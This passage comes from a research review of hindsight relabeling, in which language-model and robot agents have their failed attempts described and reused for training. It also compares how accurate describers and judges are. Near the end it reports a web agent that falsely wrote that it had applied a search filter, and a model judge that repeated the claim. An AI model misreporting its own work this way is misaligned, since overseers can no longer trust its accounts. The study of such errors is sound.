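| Learning from Hindsight | 29.1% |

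The simplest form of hindsight relabeling did poorly here, but in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, imitating described attempts worked nearly as well as training on demonstrations. Their exploration policy behaved competently from the start, whereas this robot had to imitate its own clumsy attempts. Learning from Hindsight also kept the reward for the original task, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of imitation alone. Xu and colleagues tested only one imitation method, and a version designed for robots might do better.

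*CoachSI* (2026) uses supervised training on relabeled attempts more selectively. A coach guides a simulated robot through a task with shorter instructions. The system keeps only the attempts that complete the whole task and replaces the coach's instructions with the overall one. This requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded, but no one has to describe what happened. Since the robot could already make each movement, the researchers trained only the part of the network that predicts how the scene will unfold, not the part that chooses actions, so that the robot could later complete the task without a coach.

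## How are the failures of language-model agents turned into training examples?

A language-model agent's trajectory is mostly text: the pages it read, the commands it gave and the replies it received. A second language model can read this text and describe what the agent did, without interpreting video as the describers for robots do. Researchers use the descriptions to *fine-tune* the agent (train it further on new examples) or to write notes that it reads before later tasks.

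### Single answers

The simplest case is a model that gives one answer to one question. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a model reasoning problems with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A program compared each answer with the known solution. If the answer was wrong, the program changed the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", and the model trained on the answer paired with the new instruction. This method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, alternates between collecting answers and training on them. An extra term in the training objective makes each answer more likely under its own question and instruction than under others.

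Averaged over 12 tasks from the BigBench collection, the model got 68 percent of answers right when trained with hindsight relabeling. It got 56 percent when it imitated only its own correct answers, and 64 percent after fine-tuning on the solutions themselves. The lead over fine-tuning came from two tasks, in which five or seven people swap balls and the model has to say who ends up with which ball. Fine-tuning had the higher average on the other ten tasks.

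The instruction "Generate a wrong answer" is more a judgment of the output than a description of it, because the program needs the correct solution to produce it. It fits every wrong answer equally well, and users rarely want a wrong answer. When a model picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, there may be little else to report, but an agent that takes many actions leaves more to describe.

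### Web agents that explore first

Some researchers let an agent explore without an instruction, and the instruction is written afterward. This exploration plays the same role as the exploration policy in ADEL.

Hindsight relabeling is useful on websites because a language model can't always tell in advance how a page works. A date field, for example, might accept typing or require clicks in a calendar. In *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), a model explored a site, wrote an instruction for what it had done, and then tried to carry out that instruction from the beginning. It then wrote a new instruction for the new attempt, and repeated this cycle up to five times, until it judged that the instruction and the attempt matched. The finished examples were added to the agent's prompt when a user asked for something similar, so the model's weights did not change.

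On ten difficult web tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, the average score rose from 46.8 to 61.0 out of 100. The average reached only 53.0 with a single round of labeling and no repeated attempts. On ToolQA, which tests answering questions with databases and other tools, the gain was about 2 points.

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to produce data for fine-tuning. Every four steps, a model tried to write an instruction that fitted everything the agent had done so far. If it couldn't, the system abandoned the attempt, on the assumption that a long, meaningful task should begin with a meaningful smaller one. For each situation in the remaining attempts, the model then generated an action that suited the new instruction, since the original action might have been aimless.

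Exploring a site first can produce instructions that no one could have written from seeing only the home page, such as "Find information about Eric Bailey's contributions to the byteblaze project". It also avoids requests that sound plausible but can't be carried out there.

Murty and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to collect about 10,000 examples from 20 websites, then fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on them. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, the smaller model's success rate rose from 1.0 to 16.3 percent. When a small model generated its own examples, its success rate rose only from 1 to 5 percent, so much of the gain probably came from the larger model's abilities.

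### Finding every goal in a trajectory

Hindsight Supervised Learning, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, relabels attempts that an agent makes while following instructions. The agent in their experiments is Llama-3.2-1B, and the describer is Llama-3.3-70B. The agent first trains on demonstrations in the ordinary way. Each later training step then has five parts:

1. **Attempt.** The agent tries to follow 18 instructions from the training set.
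2. **List the goals.** The describer goes through each trajectory, keeping track of where the agent is and what it is holding. It records every goal the agent achieves, including goals achieved on the way to a successful result. If there are none, the system discards the trajectory.
3. **Cut.** For each goal, the system keeps the trajectory up to the step that achieved it.
4. **Mark the relevant actions.** The describer decides whether each action was needed for that goal.
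5. **Train.** The new examples join a queue of the 100 most recent ones. The agent trains on a mixture of these and the original demonstrations, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

The labels for the agent that put a mug in the fridge, instead of cooling a cup and putting it in a cabinet, would look like this. Li and colleagues print the first, third and last actions, and the others are plausible steps between them:

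| Action | Goals achieved so far | Needed for "put a mug in a fridge"? |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the microwave | None | No |
| Go to the coffee machine | None | Yes |
| Take the mug | None | Yes |
| Go to the fridge | None | Yes |
| Open the fridge | None | Yes |
| Put the mug in the fridge | Put a mug in a fridge | Yes |

Li and colleagues exclude actions marked "no" from the training objective, which they call *masking*. The agent still reads the visit to the microwave in its history but does not learn to repeat it. Masking doesn't produce better routes, and an action can be relevant but inefficient. Li and colleagues give the example of buying several items one at a time instead of putting them all in a cart.

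Easy goals turn up more often than difficult ones, so the system also gives each example a weight that determines how often the agent trains on it:

weight = (n / T)^0.8 × n

Here n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number of actions. The mug example has n = 5 and T = 6, for a weight of 4.3. If the agent had first taken 14 more irrelevant actions, the weight would be 1.6. A longer chore with 10 relevant actions out of 12 would have a weight of 8.6, so the agent would train on it twice as often as on the mug example.

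Li and colleagues motivate masking and weighting with an upper limit on how far the agent's choices can differ from an expert's. The limit falls as the agent fits the demonstrations and the relabeled examples more closely. It rises if the relabeled examples contain poor actions or rarely cover situations that an expert would encounter. Masking reduces the first problem, and weighting is meant to reduce the second. The limit is too loose to predict performance. For a task of 40 steps, it multiplies the error from these two problems by 78, although the difference it bounds can never exceed 1.

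### What the relabeled goals added

Li and colleagues tested the method on household chores in ALFWorld, crafting items in PlanCraft (a text version of part of *Minecraft*), and buying products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They added it to ordinary fine-tuning and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response over another, in this case demonstrations over the agent's own failures.

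| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.1% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning with relabeling | 93.6% | 97.8% | 75.1% | 67.0 |
| DPO | 85.7% | 82.8% | 71.3% | 69.5 |
| DPO with relabeling | 92.9% | 94.8% | 75.4% | 70.5 |

The WebShop figures are scores out of 100 for how well the purchase matched the request. In ALFWorld, relabeling raised success in unseen rooms from 75.9 to 96.3 percent, averaged across three training runs, so the large gain was not due to chance in a single run.

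The describer has about 70 times as many parameters as the agent, so the agent might have benefited simply from a larger model's help. To check this, Li and colleagues also had the large model write extra demonstrations. The agent averaged 79.9 percent in unseen rooms when trained on these, and 87.1 percent when trained on data made with BAGEL's method. BAGEL's examples stayed fixed during training, while Hindsight Supervised Learning kept relabeling the agent's latest attempts.

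Relabeling also reduced the need for demonstrations. With relabeling and 800 demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 83.6 percent of unseen rooms, more than it did with over 3,200 demonstrations and no relabeling. It still needed some demonstrations to keep training stable. Relabeling took up almost two-thirds of the time in each training step.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method. These are the success rates in unseen rooms:

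| Version | 800 demonstrations | 1,600 | All (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 83.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Without masking | 58.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| Without weighting | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

With 800 demonstrations, removing the masking eliminated nearly all of the gain. Li and colleagues suggest that a weaker agent makes many pointless movements, such as returning repeatedly to the same cupboard. Correct descriptions therefore did little for this agent unless the describer also marked which actions to ignore.

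The version in the last row is closest to the usual idea of learning from failure, and it did worst when the agent had the most demonstrations. It scored 70.2 percent, below ordinary fine-tuning, although fine-tuning results varied by several points between runs. Li and colleagues note that a better agent fails less often, which leaves fewer attempts to relabel. This explains why the version stopped improving, but not why it fell behind. The agent may have kept training on a small and unusual set of remaining failures. When the agent had all the demonstrations, most of the full method's advantage therefore came from goals that the agent achieved along the way, including during successful attempts.

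The relabeled goals were also skewed toward easy chores, even with weighting. In the run with 800 demonstrations, simple "put" goals were the most common, and the agent succeeded at all of them. Goals of putting two objects somewhere were about as common as simple "put" goals in the original data, but only half as common in the relabeled data. An agent that sets out to place two objects often places only one, which counts as a "put".

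Examining an object under a lamp was the rarest goal, at less than 5 percent of the relabeled examples, because the agent seldom picked up an object and switched on a lamp by accident. The agent's success rate on this goal was 55 percent, the lowest of any type. Relabeling gave the agent the most practice at what it already tended to do. In a manual check, 90 percent of the labels were correct, so false labels alone are unlikely to account for the imbalance.

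### From failed searches to new requests

*AgentHER*, by Liang Ding, works only with failed attempts that someone has already collected. It relabels the overall request and leaves the trajectory unchanged. In its main example, a user asks for copper wire at under $5 per kilogram, with a minimum order below 100 kilograms. The agent searches the web and finds these suppliers:

| Supplier | Price per kilogram | Minimum order |
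|---|---|---|
| MetalWorks | $6.20 | 50 kg |
| WireWorld | $5.80 | 200 kg |
| CopperDirect | $4.90 | 500 kg |
| MicroMetals | $5.30 | 10 kg |

No supplier meets both conditions. The agent runs another search to see whether CopperDirect accepts small orders, finds that it doesn't, and recommends MicroMetals. AgentHER processes this failure in four stages:

1. **Classify the failure.** A program or language model assigns one of six types, here a violated constraint. It also gives the trajectory a weight between 0 and 1, and the system discards anything below 0.3, such as an attempt in which the agent invented what it saw. The copper search gets 0.85, because the agent worked competently toward a target it couldn't reach.
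2. **Extract the outcome.** The system lists what the agent found out, using only facts that appear in the trajectory. This is meant to stop the next stage from inventing achievements.
3. **Write a new request.** A language model writes a natural request that the trajectory fulfills and that is about as complex as the original. Here, it asks for a comparison of suppliers by price and minimum order, and for the price of the one with the lowest minimum. The model rates its confidence in the match at 0.87, and a second check gives 0.91. Both exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the system accepts the request.
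4. **Package the data.** The system turns the request and trajectory into examples for fine-tuning and DPO.

The third stage allows three tries. If none passes both checks, the system can still keep a request if the first check alone gave it a confidence of at least 0.4. The same model call that wrote the request also performs this first check.

DPO normally compares two responses to the same request. AgentHER instead pairs one trajectory with two requests and trains the agent to associate it more strongly with the new request than with the original. In the copper example, this may teach the wrong lesson, because comparing suppliers was also the right way to begin the original task. The agent's mistake was recommending MicroMetals instead of reporting that no supplier qualified. Because AgentHER has no equivalent of masking, the trajectory also keeps the search about CopperDirect's small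 orders, which the new request doesn't need.

### Results on websites and software tools

Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on WebArena from an agent based on GPT-3.5, and 5,000 failures and 2,000 successes on ToolBench, which tests whether agents can call software services correctly. The comparisons included training on the successes alone and training on the same failures with their original requests.

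| Model | WebArena: failures, original requests | WebArena: successes only | WebArena: AgentHER | ToolBench: failures, original requests | ToolBench: successes only | ToolBench: AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 23.4% | 30.5% | 61.4% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.3% | 30.8% | 38.9% | 68.9% | 75.4% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 72.9% |
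| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 17.3% | 26.1% | 52.9% | 58.3% | 69.4% |

AgentHER beat training on successes by 7 to 9 percentage points on WebArena and by 8 to 12 on ToolBench. It beat training that used the failures without relabeling them by more, 12 to 13 points on WebArena and 14 to 18 on ToolBench. The extra data alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

However, agents can learn from a failure even when it has the wrong label. Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded at 8.6 percent of WebArena tasks, so the unrelabeled failures raised its success rate by 6 points. The model may have learned from them how the pages work and how to format its commands. In another test, Ding replaced the new requests with random ones. The success rate fell from 27.8 to 21.8 percent, which was still higher than the rate after training on successes alone. By this comparison, about two-thirds of AgentHER's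 gain on WebArena depended on requests that matched the behavior.

Another weakness of the WebArena figures is that Ding used the same 812 tasks to collect the training data and to test the agents. Each test started from a fresh copy of the websites, and the new requests differed from the test instructions, but the trained agents had already seen the pages. The ToolBench experiments kept training and test data separate, and the gains there were at least as large. An agent trained only on WebArena data also scored 9.5 points higher on ToolBench with AgentHER than with successes alone. The overlap may inflate the WebArena scores, but it probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

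All of these models, and the Llama models that Li and colleagues used, are old by late 2026. Current agents would fail less often at such tasks and probably in different ways. AgentHER's gain was fairly stable across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about models several generations newer.

### Repeating or rewriting the attempt

When a trajectory doesn't quite suit its new instruction, the agent can also try again. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) summarize a failed attempt and have a language model write a task that the agent's behavior would have fulfilled. The agent then attempts this new task from the start, and a grader marks the result. About half of the failures lead to a success on the second attempt.

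When the agent is run again with the new instruction, it is trying to follow that instruction, so its trajectory is less likely to include steps that served only the old one. The second attempt also partly tests the description. If it fails, the description may have been wrong, or the agent may have achieved the goal the first time only by luck. However, the method requires another run and a way to grade a task that a model has just invented.

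BREW has another model read the agent's graded attempts and write lessons into a library, which the agent consults during later tasks. BREW doesn't train the agent's network. The model that writes the lessons draws warnings from failed attempts and instructions from successful ones, so relabeling, which turns failures into successes, adds more instructions.

| Benchmark and agent | No library | Library | Library with relabeling |
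|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (GTA1-7B with o3) | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld (GTA1-7B with GPT-5.2) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench (o4-mini) | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench (o4-mini) | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, τ²-Bench on customer service, and SpreadsheetBench on editing spreadsheets. Relabeling added 1.7 to 4.9 points, and it improved results with GPT-5.2, so it can help newer models too. Each library drew on only 20 or 30 training tasks. Relabeling also gave the agent extra attempts to learn from. Kirtania and colleagues did not compare this with the same number of extra attempts at other tasks, so some of the benefit may come from additional experience.

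In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the failed attempt instead, a method they call ECHO. In one example, an agent wandered through a simulated building and failed to pick up a grey key, but it saw a grey star on the way. The model then wrote a plan to go north, move toward the star in the northeast and pick it up. ECHO stores such plans in the agent's memory without changing the agent's network. If it has two plans for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one.

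The agent never picked up the star, so the plan for the star is a prediction of what the agent could have done rather than a description of what it did. ECHO can therefore learn from attempts that achieved nothing, but the trajectory doesn't guarantee that the plan works. Hu and colleagues gave 40 plans back to the agent, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step.

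In the first test of ECHO, a GPT-4o agent made 16 attempts in each of ten simulated buildings to fetch one of four objects. Every object returned to its starting place after each attempt, which suits ECHO because a plan for fetching an object stays correct. With ECHO, the agent's average reward was 80 percent higher than without memory and 42 percent higher than with the next best method. In a second test, the agent had to answer questions by contacting simulated colleagues. It sent about 1.6 fewer messages per question with ECHO, but was more accurate with a method that stored its general reflections on each attempt.

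### Where relabeling helps most

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that relabeling helps most when tasks are long and have many possible goals. ALFWorld allows 40 steps and includes several kinds of chores, and an agent can complete more than one in a single attempt. Relabeling raised success in unseen rooms by 19 points. PlanCraft allows 30 steps and involves only crafting, although an agent can make several items. The gain was 5 points. A WebShop attempt lasts at most 10 steps and ends with one purchase, so it can yield only one goal. The score rose by 3 points. Because the benchmarks differ in all these ways, we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most.

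The gain from relabeling also depends on the type of failure. On WebArena, AgentHER improved results by 11.2 points for incomplete attempts and 9.8 points for violated constraints, which together made up about 63 percent of the failures. The gain for tool errors was only 2.1 points, because an attempt that ends in a crash usually leaves little to describe.

In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in Craftax, an open-ended game about gathering resources and making tools. The agent was a small network rather than a language model, but a language model read a text version of each attempt and listed the tasks the agent had completed. Many of the possible goals in such a game are trivial, so the prompt forbade instructions about moving or exploring. Otherwise, the language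 model could have labeled almost any attempt "go to the tree", which would be true but not very useful.

The agent trained without the game's own rewards. It eventually followed 33 percent of the game's 22 standard instructions on average, and completed about 10 of them at least some of the time. As in ALFWorld, the agent's own habits determined what it practiced. Its practice list held only ten current instructions, and it could lose skills that rarely appeared there. It did worse at "wake up" than an agent trained on the game's rewards, which succeeded 91 percent of the time.

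AgentHER appears to have had less trouble with this imbalance. Its new requests covered 14 of 18 groups of similar tasks, compared with 11 for the original successes. But there were more than four times as many new requests as successes, and a larger sample would probably cover more groups anyway.

Relabeling also helps less as an agent improves, unless it includes successful attempts. Ding repeated the AgentHER process with new failures collected from the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent. The success rate rose from 27.8 to 29.4 percent, and then to 29.9 percent after another round. The share of failures the system could relabel fell from 73 to 68 percent, as the remaining failures became harder to turn into useful examples.

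## Is describing easier and more reliable than demonstrating or judging?

Describing is easier than demonstrating when the overseer can't operate the agent, and it can be easier than judging when people disagree on what counts as success. Reliability is harder to compare, because researchers measure it differently for each form of feedback. The highest accuracy figures for descriptions come from settings where the describer chose from a short list of goals or could decline to answer.

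### Seeing an outcome and producing one

Someone who demonstrates how to put a mug in the fridge has to choose each movement before seeing its effect, so they need to know which movements the robot can make and predict whether the gripper will hold. A describer has already seen the result, such as the mug ending up on the counter. Misra and colleagues argue that the teacher therefore doesn't need to understand the agent's actions or how the environment responds to them. Li and colleagues make the same argument for language models. Working out what an agent achieved takes perception and reasoning but doesn't require predicting the environment, which is often among the hardest parts of an agent's task.

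Li and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, both to label attempts at ALFWorld's simulated household chores and to attempt the chores. They checked 200 randomly chosen relabeled examples by hand and found that 180 were correct. When the model attempted the chores, reasoning in writing before each action, it completed 33.6 percent of them in familiar rooms and 20.9 percent in unseen rooms. It had examples to follow when acting but none when labeling. Li and colleagues take this as support for their view that relabeling is easier than carrying out the task.

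Describing a chore is probably easier than completing one in ALFWorld, but the difference between 90 percent and 21 percent exaggerates how much easier. As an agent, the model had to complete the chore it was assigned. As a describer, it only had to name a chore that another agent had completed, and many of those were easy, such as placing one object when the agent had been told to place two.

The describer's prompt also listed the six permitted types of goal. The simulator reports the effect of every action in a sentence, such as "You put the mug 1 in/on the fridge 1", so describing an attempt took little more than reading the log. In PlanCraft, the crafting game, the log lists each item the agent makes, and Li and colleagues didn't use a model to identify the items.

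The check of 200 examples covers only labels that the describer produced. It can't show which achievements the describer missed, or whether the describer was right to report none in the trajectories that the system discarded. The 90 percent therefore measures how often a reported achievement was real, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The model's low score as an agent is also partly due to a lack of preparation. Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, completed 78.4 percent of the chores in unseen rooms after training on demonstrations. A fairer test, which nobody appears to have run, would prepare one model equally for both roles, use the same goals in each, and count the achievements the model fails to report as well as those it reports falsely.

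### A closed question and an open one

A description can carry much more information than a judgment. A pass or fail mark provides at most one bit. Operators carried out 551 commands in Xiao and colleagues' robot kitchen, and naming one of them would provide about nine bits if all were equally likely (log₂ 551 ≈ 9.1). Misra and colleagues expect this extra information to reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. The describer also doesn't need a standard of success.

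But a describer has more to get right than a judge, who only answers a question someone else has asked. The describer has to decide what to mention and in how much detail. For the same attempt, "put the mug on the counter", "move the blue mug next to the kettle" and "clear the table" could all be true. A describer is also less likely to be right by chance. If half of the attempts are successes, a judge who guesses at random will be right half of the time, while a describer who picks one of 551 commands at random will be right 0.2 percent of the time. An accuracy of 90 percent is therefore a greater achievement for a describer with many options than for a judge.

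Describing an attempt completely and accurately can't be much easier than judging it, because such a description is enough to tell whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose a robot's owner asked for a clean mug in the fridge. If the description covers everything relevant to this request, anyone can compare the two and see whether the robot succeeded. To write it, the describer has to find out whether the mug was clean, as a judge would.

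However, training doesn't require complete descriptions. A describer who can't tell whether the mug was clean can write "put a mug in the fridge", which is true either way. If the task required a clean mug, a judge would have to decide whether it was clean. Describing can be easier than judging because the describer can choose which true statement to make. Describers lose this advantage if the overseer wants descriptions to reveal every failure.

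Judging is easier than describing when a simple check exists. A unit test, which runs code and compares the output with the expected one, can reject a faulty program in a fraction of a second. Someone describing the same program as an instruction would have to work out what it computes, which may be something nobody would request. An owner who finds a cracked plate in the dishwasher can also reject the robot's work without having watched it load the dishes.

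Describing is easier when people disagree about the standard. Two owners who disagree about whether a robot has "tidied the living room" can still agree that it put the books on the shelf. Descriptions can also be more useful for attempts that end far from the goal. If every attempt fails, pass or fail marks are easy to give, but the agent learns nothing from them. Ranking the failures would mean deciding whether a robot that dropped the mug came closer to success than one that put a plate in the fridge. A describer can report both outcomes without deciding this, if the robot's behavior is coherent enough to put into words.

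### How accurately people describe behavior

Researchers usually test a description of a route through a building by giving it to someone else and checking whether that person stops within three meters of the goal.

This test is better than checking whether two describers agree, because correct descriptions can differ a lot. Anderson and colleagues collected three descriptions of each path in their dataset, Room-to-Room, and found that the level of detail varied widely. One worker directed the robot to "office 359", while another called the same place the first room on the left. In *Can LLMs Generate Human-Like Wayfinding Instructions?* (2024), participants watched a video of a path, wrote an instruction for it and then read one that a model had written. Although 43.3 percent considered the model's instruction different from their own, 73.3 percent believed it would lead an agent to the right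 room. The instructions differed mainly in which landmarks they mentioned.

In a test of 1,390 Room-to-Room directions, people following them succeeded 86.4 percent of the time, with a bonus for stopping close enough to the goal. For *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) collected new descriptions of 340 paths from the same dataset and had three people follow each one, with a success rate of 75.1 percent.

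*Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) introduced a larger dataset with longer and less direct routes, which annotators described aloud. Followers succeeded 93.9 percent of the time, but this figure was calculated after selection. If two followers failed with the same description, the researchers had another annotator describe the route and kept the most successful of the resulting pairs. In *Less is More* (2021), people succeeded 78 percent of the time with human descriptions of routes from this dataset. The difference suggests selection may account for much of the higher figure.

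These success rates may understate the accuracy of the descriptions, because a follower can get lost despite good directions. They may also overstate it, because people can work around mistakes. Zhao and colleagues measured this by deliberately damaging the human-written descriptions:

| Change to the description | Followers who reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Sentences or clauses removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% |
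| Direction words swapped, such as "left" for "right" | 58.9% |
| Objects and places swapped, such as "bedroom" for "bathroom" | 51.3% |

Even when the descriptions named the wrong objects and places, about half of the people following them reached the destination. A 75 percent success rate therefore doesn't mean that 75 percent of the descriptions were free of errors. A person who finds no bathroom where the directions place one can try the next door, but an algorithm that imitates the described route doesn't correct for the error.

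People also leave things out. For *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 participants looked at pictures of a robot's situation and gave it directions. Their directions often captured the general task but omitted precise details of space or time. In a trial of 100 episodes, the robot found its target 72 percent of the time with directions in this colloquial style and 78 percent with directions from a language model, but it completed slightly more episodes with the human style, 23 percent compared with 20. The missing details had no consistent effect on the robot's performance, though the participants were telling it where to go rather than describing what it had done.

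Like the earlier evidence from human describers, these studies don't cover the confused behavior of an agent early in training.

### How accurately models describe behavior

Zhao and colleagues also tested two older models that researchers had widely used to write descriptions for training navigation agents. People who followed the models' descriptions reached the goal 36 to 48 percent of the time. The better model only slightly outperformed a program that filled in templates. Training on the models' descriptions had still improved agents, so a description can be useful in training even if a person can't reliably follow it.

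The model in *Less is More* learned to pick out the landmarks that human describers mention. People following its descriptions succeeded 71 percent of the time on Room-to-Room, almost as often as with human descriptions. On the longer routes, their success rate was 62 percent, 16 points lower than with human descriptions.

*VTInstructor* (2026) tested more recent general-purpose models. Each model received a few examples of human-written directions and then described routes from a sequence of images. The researchers gave all the descriptions to the same navigation model and recorded how often it stopped at the goal, and how often it passed close enough to the goal at any point:

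| Who described the route | Stopped at the goal | Passed the goal at some point |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 48.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 | 45.5% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.7% | 48.8% |

With Grok 4's descriptions, the navigation model came close to the goal almost as often as with human ones but was much less likely to stop there. The gap was even larger with Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions, at 27 points. Many descriptions evidently conveyed the general direction of the route better than its end, which matters in training because the end usually determines what the agent achieved. Some of the gap may have arisen because the navigation model had trouble with unfamiliar phrasing. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so the figures are more useful for showing what goes wrong than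 for ranking current models.

A describer trained for this task did slightly better than people, at 63.3 percent. It had the advantage of images marked with the path, the angle of each turn and the position of the goal. Its training also rewarded it for writing directions that resembled human-written ones, so it may have learned a style that suited the navigation model. The result doesn't show that it described routes more accurately than people did.

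Models have been similarly uneven at describing what robots did. About 60 percent of the descriptions were accurate in work by Glossop and colleagues, and 69 percent were accurate in the best-performing set from Xiao and colleagues.

Text logs have produced better results. Among the new requests that passed *AgentHER*'s checks, human raters accepted 97.1 percent of those for failed web tasks and 96.0 percent of those for tasks with software tools. On the web tasks, the system rejected 28.5 percent of the failed attempts. An earlier version with a single model as the judge rejected 22.0 percent, and 94.1 percent of its requests were correct. The option to decline is therefore important to the describer's reliability. Declining is reasonable for training, where a missing example usually does less harm than a false one, but it is less suitable for an overseer who needs an account of every attempt.

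### How accurately people and models judge attempts

People don't always agree even on whether an agent succeeded. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by web agents. On a subset that two experts reviewed, they agreed about success 89.3 percent of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments of 931 attempts by agents that operate phones. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4 percent of the time before they discussed their differences.

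If both annotators in a pair are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, these agreement rates imply that each is right about 94 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because people tend to find the same attempts difficult, but it shows that human judgment, often the standard for testing models, is sometimes wrong.

Both studies compared language models with the final human labels, and with rules that benchmark designers had written to check each task:

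| Judge | Share of its "success" verdicts that were correct | Share of real successes it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web tasks | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Written rules, web tasks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, phone tasks | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2, phone tasks | 93.7% | 75.6% |
| Written rules, phone tasks | 98.6% | 87.2% |

Of the 12 model judges that Lù and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had the best score in the first column, so about 30 percent or more of every judge's "success" verdicts were wrong. The newer judges did better on phone tasks, but the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. The phone figures in the table come from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used. Across all six, accuracy ranged from 76 to 91 percent, depending on the model and how the researchers presented the attempts to it.

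Written rules can be very reliable when they mark an attempt as a success, but they miss other successes. When a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, one rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence.

Model judges become more reliable when they can withhold approval, just as describers do when they can decline to answer. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini. When at least three methods had to approve an attempt, 90.0 percent of the accepted attempts were real successes, and the judges recognized 93.3 percent of all successes. Requiring five approvals raised the share of accepted attempts that were real successes to 95.1 percent, but reduced the share of all successes recognized to 67.4 percent.

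Some mistakes by judges are mistakes of description. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found it and added it to the cart but didn't buy it. In explaining its verdict, the judge wrote that the agent had "purchased" the cereal. The same model could have made this error when describing the attempt for training. Wang and colleagues also found judges that missed changes because no screenshot showed them, and a describer with the same screenshots would miss them too.

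Other mistakes are more specific to judging. Wang and colleagues found 78 attempts that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong when Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the judge. In 27, the judge overlooked a condition in the instruction, such as the requirement that a parking lot be the "nearest" one. In another 27, it accepted a partly finished task. A describer could have avoided many of these errors by writing "find a parking lot" or naming only the finished part.

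The describer's freedom to leave things out doesn't help when the overseer wants to know what else the agent did. Lù and colleagues asked judges whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. Experts agreed with only about 7 percent of the attempts that GPT-4o mini flagged. It caught between 32 and 76 percent of the real cases, depending on how the researchers showed it the web pages. GPT-4o mini is old and small, but it did far better at recognizing success. A describer who has to give a full account of an attempt would also face this harder problem.

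### Does knowing the instruction bias the describer?

The original instruction can help a describer because it names the objects that matter and suggests the right level of detail. But a describer who knows the robot was supposed to put the mug in the fridge may be quicker to believe that it did. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving a describer the same trajectories with and without the instruction. The nearest evidence comes from judges, who always know the instruction.

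Lù and colleagues compared a GPT-4o judge's estimates of four agents' success rates on three benchmarks with the experts' estimates. The judge's estimate was too high in nine of the 12 comparisons, too low in two and equal in one. For one agent on WebArena, the experts put the success rate at 33.3 percent and the judge put it at 52.6 percent.

The instruction may not be the cause of this, because the judge could also read the agent's reasoning. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Hiding the instruction from a describer would not remove this influence, since an agent's reasoning usually includes its goal and its assessment of its progress.

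Wang and colleagues found that the direction of the bias depends on the model, so knowing the instruction doesn't make every model lean toward success. Qwen2.5-VL-72B made 78 errors on the hard cases, and in 71 of them it accepted a failure as a success. GPT-5-mini made 48 errors on these cases, and in 30 of them it rejected a success, often because it relied too much on the final screenshot.

A list of permitted goals could create a similar bias. One false label that Li and colleagues found was "put a cool tomato in fridge", when the agent had used the fridge to cool a tomato but had not left it there. None of the six permitted goal types covered cooling an object without putting it somewhere, so the closest label included a step that the agent never took. Li and colleagues don't explain the mistake, but the restriction may have encouraged it.

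Developers have tried to limit these problems, for example with the warning in Xu and colleagues' prompt. *AgentHER* shows the describer the original request as a guide to style, but the new request must not refer to it. The system processes only failed attempts, which makes a false report of success on the original task easier to rule out, but someone or something must first judge which attempts failed.

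### Time and effort

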